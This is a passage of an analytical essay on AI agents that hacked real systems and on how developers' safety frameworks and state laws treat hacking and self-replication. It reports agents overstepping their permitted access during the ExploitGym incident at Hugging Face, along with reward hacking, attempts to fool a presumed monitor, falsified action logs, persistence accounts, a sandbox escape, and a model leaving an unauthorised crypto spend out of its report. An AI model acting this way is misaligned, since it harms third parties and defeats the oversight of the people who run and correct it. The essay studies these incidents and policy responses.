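The most important omission may be the ability to stay undetected. In Palisade's trials nobody was trying to shut the copies down, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. Defenders could notice a replicating agent by signs such as a 119-gigabyte transfer, for the largest Qwen model, or expensive chips that suddenly become busy. Air and colleagues reply that such traffic is normal at companies that work with AI, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy making one attempt an hour for ten days, with a 19% success rate, would leave about 46 new copies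 if it could find 240 suitable machines. But the ten-day median covers intrusions of every kind, most of which use far less of a victim's computing power and are easier to miss.

An agent running on a commercial model with secret weights would also have to steal those weights or spread a different model. RepliBench is the only one of these tests designed to measure weight theft, and the models struggled when the protections were realistic. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a capability that triggers safeguards by itself.

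Someone who wants to release a self-replicating agent can supply several of the missing steps by choosing an open-weight model, preparing the installation as Guan and colleagues did, renting the first machines and providing a list of targets. Air and colleagues put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour for the largest Qwen model and $1 to $2 for the smaller ones. An agent that nobody released would have to do all of this itself and would also need a reason to start.

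## Have AI agents broken into systems without being told to?

In the replication experiments, researchers told the agents to break in. Until 2026 there was little evidence about whether agents would attack a computer without being told to. That year OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported agents that had attacked, or tried to attack, real systems that nobody had told them to target. None of these cases led to a lasting loss of control. They are also hard to interpret as evidence of what agents are inclined to do, because the largest ones happened during hacking tests, and in the single largest the developer had switched off its usual safeguards.

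### A test that many agents could not pass

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions prohibited any other route. OpenAI had switched off its safety filters to measure the most its models could do.

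Three outsiders later investigated on OpenAI's premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Much of the trouble began with the test itself. ExploitGym's developers didn't mean to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent with one of these tasks and a large budget could spend days looking for another way to pass. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could leave messages there.

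On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on an unsanctioned message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have just submitted it, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a second model to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in a forbidden way. Hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to fool this second check, which did not exist. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

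The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents suspected that the site held files from earlier runs of the test that might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% joined in.

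OpenAI found that the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's public service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

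OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its agents were responsible, despite earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the software service. After finding that agents had taken over the service, OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day.

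### The agents that came afterwards

On 19 July, the day before the discovery, agents in a further test run attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator control over part of its research systems. This set off the alert that led investigators to Hugging Face.

Some of these agents ran on a different model from the ones that led the July attack. They found credentials and code that earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. METR also saw signs that a later group had rediscovered the message board and adopted a method the first group had invented for proving who wrote a message.

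No agent had copied its weights anywhere. The project could continue without this because OpenAI kept starting new agents by the thousand, and the old agents' notes and tools were still there. Self-replication, which Palisade's agents needed to produce successors, is therefore only one way for a project to outlive the agent that began it.

The agents took steps to keep their access, known as persistence, much as a human intruder would. In late June one created a lasting user account on OpenAI's software service, and during the attack on Hugging Face another built a tool for sending further instructions to captured servers. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

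### What the agents were after

METR could read the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. To say that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something here is shorthand for what this text contained. METR took the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI model label their motives. An agent could have several:

- 97 were interested in how the scoring worked, or in getting at the scorer itself.
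- 89 hoped to find solutions or the records of earlier attempts.
- 66 were interested in shared computing or login details.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour.
- 21 were helping other agents.

When asked for one main motive per agent, the model chose the scoring for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were chiefly looking for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The two aims overlap because records of earlier attempts could serve either, and METR acknowledges that they were often hard to tell apart.

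The 66 agents that sought computing resources and login details matter most for the view that the risks from misuse and from autonomous agents overlap in hacking. Omohundro predicted that a system with almost any goal would gather resources, and two-thirds of this sample sought them only to get a pass mark.

His other prediction, that such systems would protect themselves, was less accurate. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to do this while it still had a very large budget, reasoning that the sacrifice was rational because its own chance of passing was already close to zero. An agent that gives up its run so readily would be poorly suited to escaping, but the group that gained from these sacrifices did get into Hugging Face.

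Most of the agents METR examined seem to have recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to his data because it would mean deceiving him. Such restraint was unusual. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but went ahead anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

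The agents put far more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people. They studied how to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain altered entries, all of them small, obvious tests. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents hiding from humans. In the clearest case, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code.

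Altered records could have made the incident worse, because a record that agents change to fool a machine also misleads the people who read it later, whatever the agents intended. The alterations METR has found so far were crude enough for people to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### What six days on site could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the period they would examine. That period did not include the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their report also does not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

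OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it edited with in mind the possibility that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Readers might allow for this when judging the report's tone, though METR stands by its findings.

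The bigger weakness is that METR relied for most of its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the attackers, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Its account of the disguised code change did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

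These problems affect some findings much more than others. The counts of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages are fairly solid. The message count comes from a stored copy of the board. METR also took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. The motive counts are less reliable, because a model assigned the labels and nobody had time to check them carefully. METR also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A simple experiment would have been to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for a way out.

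### Other cases

Anthropic first reported that its models had breached three organisations, and later added a fourth case. In all four, a hacking test was connected to the internet by mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read someone's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. An unreleased model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

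These cases look less like defiance than the one at Hugging Face. An agent in a practice exercise has little reason to expect that its target is a real company, and two of the four models made some attempt to stop. But Opus 4.7 deleted real people's records, and its mistaken belief that they were fictional did not reduce the harm to those people.

AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, where it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Hindustan Times reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The 19 actions included the attempts to trick real people into spreading malware. Mythos 5 isn't necessarily eight times as prone to such behaviour, because one run can produce several actions and the comparison depends on how many runs each model had. ABC News also includes Meta on the list.

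In September, AISI reported on tests run entirely in simulation, so no real system was at risk. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Because an agent completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, the difference could reflect skill, inclination to attack, or both. If each model tried in half its runs, Astra would have succeeded in about 58% of its attempts and Sol in about 13%, and the whole difference would be skill. If each instead succeeded in half its attempts, Astra would have tried in about 58% of its runs and Sol in about 13%, and the whole difference would be inclination. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would show how much each factor contributes.

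Reports in the autumn described agents whose assigned work had nothing to do with hacking. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI models that were assigned to look up public data but broke into the live systems behind it and took records that were not public. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report. Test cryptocurrency normally has no market value.

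On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after a reset of its working memory, had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects but isn't sure that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads).

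In an older case, from December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent model noted unauthorised attempts by the agent to mine cryptocurrency and to open connections that could let an outside machine past a firewall. Mining turns computing power into money, which Segerie's self-funding copies would have to do, and this is one of the few reports of an agent trying it.

The table covers three questions about each case. "Not reported" in the last column means only that the published accounts don't mention it.

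| Case | Asked to hack something? | Went beyond its target? | Copied itself or tried to persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | No | Yes, tried to get past internet restrictions and used strangers' logins | Left notes for other agents; no copy reported |
| OpenAI's software service, June–July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Created a lasting account; no copy reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Kept control of captured servers; no copy reported |
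| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Regained access that earlier agents had held; no copy reported |
| Anthropic, four cases | Yes | Yes, after a mistaken internet connection | Not reported |
| AISI, 10 of 122 runs | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes, but only in simulation | Not reported |
| OpenAI models looking up public data | No | Yes | Not reported |
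| OpenAI model spending a stranger's cryptocurrency | No | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI's email scripts, disclosed November 2026 | Apparently not | No, it never ran them | Not reported |
| Alibaba's ROME, December 2025 | Apparently not | Yes, it attempted to | Not reported |

The last column has no confirmed case of self-replication. Nearly every row has a yes in the second column, partly because a case without one would rarely have made the news.

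### How many cases there are

Nobody knows how often agents break into systems without being told to. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state also alleges that agents got into a foreign government's databases containing health information. The state says that when it asked OpenAI for documents, the company sent a 14-page letter about events that were already public.

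OpenAI had started to publish more before the lawsuit. In September, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By 26 September it had warned over 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, and some activity falls short of a break-in. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes an alleged case that lasted three months. Scanning a site that often is a nuisance and may be a search for weaknesses, but it is not an intrusion.

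The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counts reported loss-of-control incidents of all kinds. According to Hindustan Times, it counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That is about 340 incidents in a month, more than all the AI-assisted attacks *AI Hacking Incidents* had listed by mid-November, so the count must include many small lapses. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July may also have raised the count, because people tend to report more of whatever is in the news.

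### Hacking tests and ordinary work

The more serious selection problem is that the well-documented cases come from hacking tests. An agent in such a test is told to break into something and given tools for doing it, and its filters may be off. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions in July. The hospital's ordering agent in the dialysis example has no such instructions, and its filters are on if it runs on a commercial model, so the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about how it would behave.

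Even within the test, the attack rate depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of them. Among the 533 agents already on the message board, over 90% attacked. The first figure may be low because few agents had an impossible task and came across the board. The second reflects what agents did once they were there. Neither is a rate for AI agents in general. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, they could read one another's messages, and most joined within hours of one another, so the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

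OpenAI's training runs two months earlier provide better evidence about ordinary work. On 8 May an agent was asked to complete a spreadsheet, but the files it needed were on Google Drive and it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to reach the internet through the internal software service, but failed. On 12 May another agent needed a file from a protein database and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May an agent that did have internet access used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face for the same file. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the software service to get onto the internet.

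Nobody had asked these agents to hack anything. They differed from the July agents mainly in scale. Like the July agents, they had a task they could not finish, a shared service they could misuse, other agents to ask, and a guess that Hugging Face might have the answer. From what the reports show, the cases involving the data portals and the cryptocurrency wallet also fit this pattern. These agents all seem to have had a blocked task and some way around the block, and hacking tests provide both unusually often.

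The May episodes were mostly small, and they happened inside OpenAI during training, not while customers were using the models. OpenAI also found no link between the Hugging Face activity of 26 May and the July break-in. But OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the July attack was in training while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. If agents that took these routes finished more tasks, training would have rewarded them for it, and the model would have had the habit before ExploitGym began. METR did not examine whether this happened, which is one of the most useful things an investigator with access to the training records could find out.

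### Whether to call these agents rogue

Whether the July agents count as rogue, with aims that nobody had set or approved, depends on whether one looks at their final aim or at the steps they took to reach it. Their final aim was to do well on a test, which is what OpenAI wanted. Similarly, a student who breaks into the school office to read the exam paper still wants to pass the exam. Judged by that aim, the agents were reward hacking on an enormous scale, and they broke the rules without having an aim of their own.

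OpenAI leans toward this view, calling the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations and describing reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing. Considerable evidence supports this. More than a quarter of the tasks were impossible, the agents shared a service that allowed them to communicate, and OpenAI let a run continue after its own monitoring had raised an alarm. The attack might not have happened if any of these had been different. The lesson would then be to fix the tests and the sandboxes, and there would be no need to assume anything alarming about the agents' motives.

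Weak containment, however, explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Some of their actions are also hard to explain as pursuing a score. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, passed on their work when their budgets ran out, and ended their own runs to benefit other agents. Nobody had told them to help other agents cheat, which is the best reason to call them rogue. But a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been applying a trained habit where it wasn't intended.

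Schneier's comparison with genies doesn't fit the July agents very well either. ExploitGym's instructions stated plainly which flaw an agent should use, and the agents discussed the restriction at length while looking for ways around it, so clearer wording probably wouldn't have helped much. The comparison works better for the agents that broke into data portals, if their instructions mentioned only the data, not how to get it.

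Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used a stronger term at a conference in November, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He gave the takeover of part of OpenAI's own computers as his example. That case does not meet the narrow definition used here, in which regaining control is hard or impossible. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down what the agents had set up, disabled 311 of the software repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed the accounts the agents had created.

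Russell's description fits better under the definition that Hindustan Times attributes to a United Nations scientific panel on AI, a situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI repaired the software service on 5 and 6 July, but agents were misusing it again by 8 July, and OpenAI took another twelve days to learn what they were doing. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and these intruders were OpenAI's own agents on its own machines. Hugging Face, which did not know who was attacking it, shut the agents out in about two days. OpenAI controlled the machines in the sense that it could switch them off, but only once it knew there was a reason to.

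If impossible tasks and leaky sandboxes fully explain the behaviour, it should become rare once developers have fixed both. If the agents have acquired a lasting readiness to go around obstacles, it should continue wherever they meet an obstacle they can get around. The first hint of which explanation is right comes from 20 September, when an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had already introduced what it called security hardening. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run went on for another two hours before people stepped in.

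One such escape fits both explanations, because the sandbox still had a gap and an agent still went through it. The email scripts are harder to explain as reward hacking, since no known test score or blocked task accounts for them. They are also the weakest case in the table, because they were only a few lines of code that never ran. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights another case with no obvious connection to a score, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". If cases like these become common in agents doing routine work with their filters on, it will be much harder to attribute them to the tests.

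## Did cyber rise on the policy agenda because of autonomous agents?

Governments and developers were already worried about "cyber", officials' shorthand for hacking and the defence against it, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One explanation is that they worried because hacking is a risk from both misuse and rogue agents. If so, rules on hacking and self-replication should have developed together, definitions of the hacking danger should mention agents that act alone, and concern should have grown most after the public learned that agents had broken into systems without being told to.

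### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Developers use *safety frameworks* to set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023 and has revised it often, so its changes of mind are easy to follow. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) said catastrophe could come from people who deliberately misuse models or from models that act against their designers' intent.

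The policy itself (Anthropic, 2023) listed hacking under misuse, beside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and self-replication under a separate heading, "Autonomy and replication". A model would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate. Only replication had a numerical threshold, which was passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as passing a task. Anthropic planned to write tests for misuse later, starting with biological weapons.

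Hacking was nevertheless part of the replication test. Three of the five sample tasks were to steal access keys, spread a simple worm across a test network, and break into a mock server. The other two were to train a hidden fault into an open-weight model and to add a feature to a web program. A model had to pass three of the five, so at least one would have been a hacking task. Anthropic was treating hacking as one part of an agent's independence, much as the convergence argument does. But it described the tasks as placeholders and later replaced them.

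In October 2024, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not by itself trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original threshold in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at that level called for ASL-3. The new checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, which a model could reach without breaking into anything.

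Hacking got its own entry in the same revision. Anthropic defined "Cyber Operations" as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". It set no threshold and promised only to keep assessing the risk, partly because the same skills might turn out to help defenders. The definition does not specify whether a person or the model starts the attack. Anthropic said it would consult hacking experts and consider releasing models in phases or giving some users more access than others. The last two measures control what customers can use, which suggests that Anthropic was thinking mainly of human attackers.

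An online critique, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that apart from one remark in brackets about replication, the 2024 policy ignored models that steal their own weights, scheme or need controlling. The 2023 policy had used the term "containment", which was meant to cover a model escaping as well as a thief taking it, while the 2024 policy referred only to security. The criticism is fair about escape but slightly too strong about scheming, because Anthropic did expect to need a case about models "pursuing misaligned goals" once they could automate its research. The 2023 policy also offered less protection than the word "containment" implied. Anthropic wrote that year that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights, so it designed the ASL-3 security rules mostly against human thieves.

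By February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy, it had a reason to connect hacking with agents. It explained that language models had been essentially chat programs in 2023 but could now take many steps by themselves, and that each new ability had brought new risks. Yet none of the four thresholds in the rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for hacking or replication. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI that automates research, and one is for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets.

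An AI saboteur of this kind needs only the access its developer has given it and some ability to deceive, so it doesn't have to break into a system or reach a second machine. Anthropic still worried about autonomy, but now more about agents that people had given access to their systems than about agents that escape. Air and colleagues correctly reported that Anthropic first downgraded replication and then dropped it. More precisely, replication stopped triggering safeguards in 2024, and Anthropic removed the checkpoint in 2026.

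Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 and revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three more times by 8 July. The changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for late April and May concern outside reviewers and biological weapons. The July version (Anthropic, 2026) mostly changed how the company reports risks and when it would consider AI research automated. It added no threshold for hacking, although hacking by Anthropic's model had just alarmed politicians.

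Part of the reason may be that Anthropic has a high threshold for catastrophe. In 2023 it counted only events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By 2026 it was writing about existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Even NotPetya's damage would fall far short of either standard.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Air and colleagues also report that OpenAI moved self-replication to a lower category, as the two versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* show. The first, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: hacking, persuasion, model autonomy (which included self-replication), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Self-replication became a "research category", which the company studies but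 doesn't use to hold up a release.

Long-range autonomy, another research category, covers models that carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI had therefore considered agents that hack on their own, but it listed them as a topic for study and kept hacking on the tracked list for other reasons.

OpenAI's definition of replication is more favourable to the convergence view. It limits the category to agents that cause severe harm without using an ability OpenAI already tracks, so the rules on hacking would cover an agent that copied itself by hacking. In that sense, the hacking category now includes part of the concern about replication. But those rules depend on what a model can do, regardless of who starts the hacking, and OpenAI could have written the same rules with only criminals in mind.

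Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 covered both self-replication and hacking. One threshold was for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented machines. Another was for a model that could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another was for a model that could help an amateur carry out severe attacks. In February 2025 the company removed the replication threshold and added thresholds for models that might reason their way into undermining human control. By September 2025 it had a single hacking threshold, which it placed under misuse and defined by how much a model helps attackers.

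| Developer | Hacking at first | Hacking later | Self-replication at first | Self-replication later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under misuse, without a test (2023) | Under assessment (2024), then no threshold (2026) | Triggers stronger safeguards (2023) | Checkpoint (2024), then no threshold (2026) |
| OpenAI | Tracked (2023) | Tracked (2025) | Tracked as part of autonomy (2023) | Research category (2025) |
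| Google DeepMind | Two thresholds (2024) | One threshold, under misuse (2025) | Threshold (2024) | No threshold (2025) |

OpenAI and Google kept treating AI hacking as a priority risk while giving replication less weight. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers took hacking seriously mainly because an escaping agent would need it, since their concern about hacking should then have weakened when they stopped treating escape as urgent.

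The frameworks don't rule the idea out, though. A company could believe that hacking will one day help agents escape and still think today's agents are too bad at replicating to need a rule about replication. Anthropic's 2024 explanation was close to this, since it rejected only the level of replication the company had first chosen.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU's Code of Practice tells developers of general-purpose AI how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters named cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks, along with harmful manipulation and weapons risks (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). The final text of July 2025 puts self-replication under loss of control. The drafters described cyber offence as enabling large-scale attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious actors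 to carry out.

According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum divides the dangers in much the same way, into weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Separate entries don't prove that the drafters thought the dangers unrelated, just as an insurer may list fire and explosion separately while knowing that one often causes the other. But the European text describes the hacking danger as help to human attackers, which matches the human-attacker view.

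California's legislators took a different approach. Their law on advanced AI, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
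- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Weapons are therefore classed under AI helping people, and cyberattacks under AI acting without supervision. This classification is the clearest documentary support for linking hacking with autonomous agents.

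However, the clause depends on supervision, not on who wanted the attack. Suppose the attack on the dialysis supplier did more than $1 billion of damage. It would fall outside the clause if the criminal had broken in himself with a chatbot's help, but probably inside if he had given an agent the supplier's name and left it unsupervised. It would probably also fall inside if the hospital's ordering agent had broken in without being asked. GTG-1002's campaign might not qualify however much damage it did, because people approved the main steps. In effect, the drafters grouped misuse with rogue agents when nobody supervises the agent, and covered evasion of control in a separate clause.

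An earlier California bill shows that this was a choice. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate clause on cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which covered models that gave people precise instructions for an attack. A year later, the definition no longer included help to human hackers. Legislators may have come to see autonomous attacks as the greater danger. They may also have wanted to avoid making developers answerable for advice that security staff need as much as criminals do.

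California's low damage threshold also explains how hacking could be prominent in its law but missing from Anthropic's thresholds. An AI version of NotPetya would cause about ten times the state's $1 billion figure in damage. Anthropic noted the difference and covers laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

New York legislators put more emphasis on autonomy and less on hacking. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 covered weapons and anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A cyberattack could qualify, but the definition did not single it out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

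The idea of an unsupervised agent influenced American law on AI hacking before anyone had publicly reported an agent breaking into a real company unasked. Both states had already written their definitions by then, and SB 53 also came before Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

### The test of dates

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July 2026. By then, hacking had been in the leading developers' frameworks for two to almost three years. Europe had written it into a code and California into a law, and the UK's AI Security Institute was regularly testing models for it. The US government had temporarily held back Mythos and GPT-5.6. Nobody has a scale for how high a subject stands on the policy agenda, but most of these milestones came first.

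The testimony officials heard shortly before July is better evidence of their reasons. On 4 June, a US House cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on AI. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, described the danger as people misusing capable tools, and his evidence was about human attackers. Groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at several stages of their attacks. One attacker had written malware that used AI models to produce malicious functions while it ran, and unskilled criminals were making money by selling ransomware that AI had written.

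Meserole repeatedly mentioned that agents could now work autonomously, but as a reason to fear whoever was using them. In his advice on securing agents, he wrote of unpredictable failures and of outsiders getting at private data through an agent. He did not describe an agent that attacks someone against its developer's wishes. His testimony is limited as evidence because the Forum's members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little to gain from telling Congress that their own agents might be the attackers. It still shows what the industry's representative thought would explain the subject to politicians.

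July is an imperfect dividing line, because policymakers could have connected hacking with disobedient agents before the summer, and a few had begun to. According to Air and colleagues, Mythos had already found and exploited real flaws and escaped a sandbox by the time Anthropic presented it in April. Alibaba's researchers had reported that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had included loss of control in their bill in September 2025.

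Companies and governments took several steps on AI safety after July. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was changing its safety framework, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and regular talks on "super intelligence", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Its main elements are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

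These commitments cover what developers do with their own systems, so they would do little against a criminal with an open-weight model and make more sense as a response to agents that get out of tests. The accord is voluntary, and the dates don't prove that the break-ins caused the commitments, because Amodei's essay and other pressures came in the same weeks. But the dates fit the more limited claim that the break-ins gave policymakers a new reason to care about a subject they had already taken up.

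### Other causes of the rise

Attacks by people are the most obvious alternative explanation. When Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February, he told the AI news site Transformer that safeguards were falling behind. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that his example was GTG-1002's use of Claude Code. He also spoke of early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness in models, which he said had been only theoretical until that year, but he did not use hacking to illustrate them. Bengio takes loss of control very seriously, so his choice of a human attack to show what was wrong with safeguards against hacking counts in favour of this explanation.

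Attacks by people using AI explain the later growth in policy attention to cyber better than its beginning. There had been hardly any such attacks when developers added hacking to their frameworks in 2023 and early 2024. Even for 2024, *AI Hacking Incidents* lists none in which AI did the hacking itself. The developers were anticipating misuse, presumably because criminals and spies had been hacking for decades and would want better tools.

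Claude Mythos Preview is the best single explanation for cyber's rise on the policy agenda in the spring of 2026. Інше ТВ dates politicians' alarm to the model, and the House hearing took place two months after Anthropic presented it. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges. Meserole told Congress that its arrival should not have surprised anyone. An AI system had found and repaired a flaw in a common database program during a DARPA contest in 2024. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 previously unknown flaws using the models then available, and Google's system found about 20.

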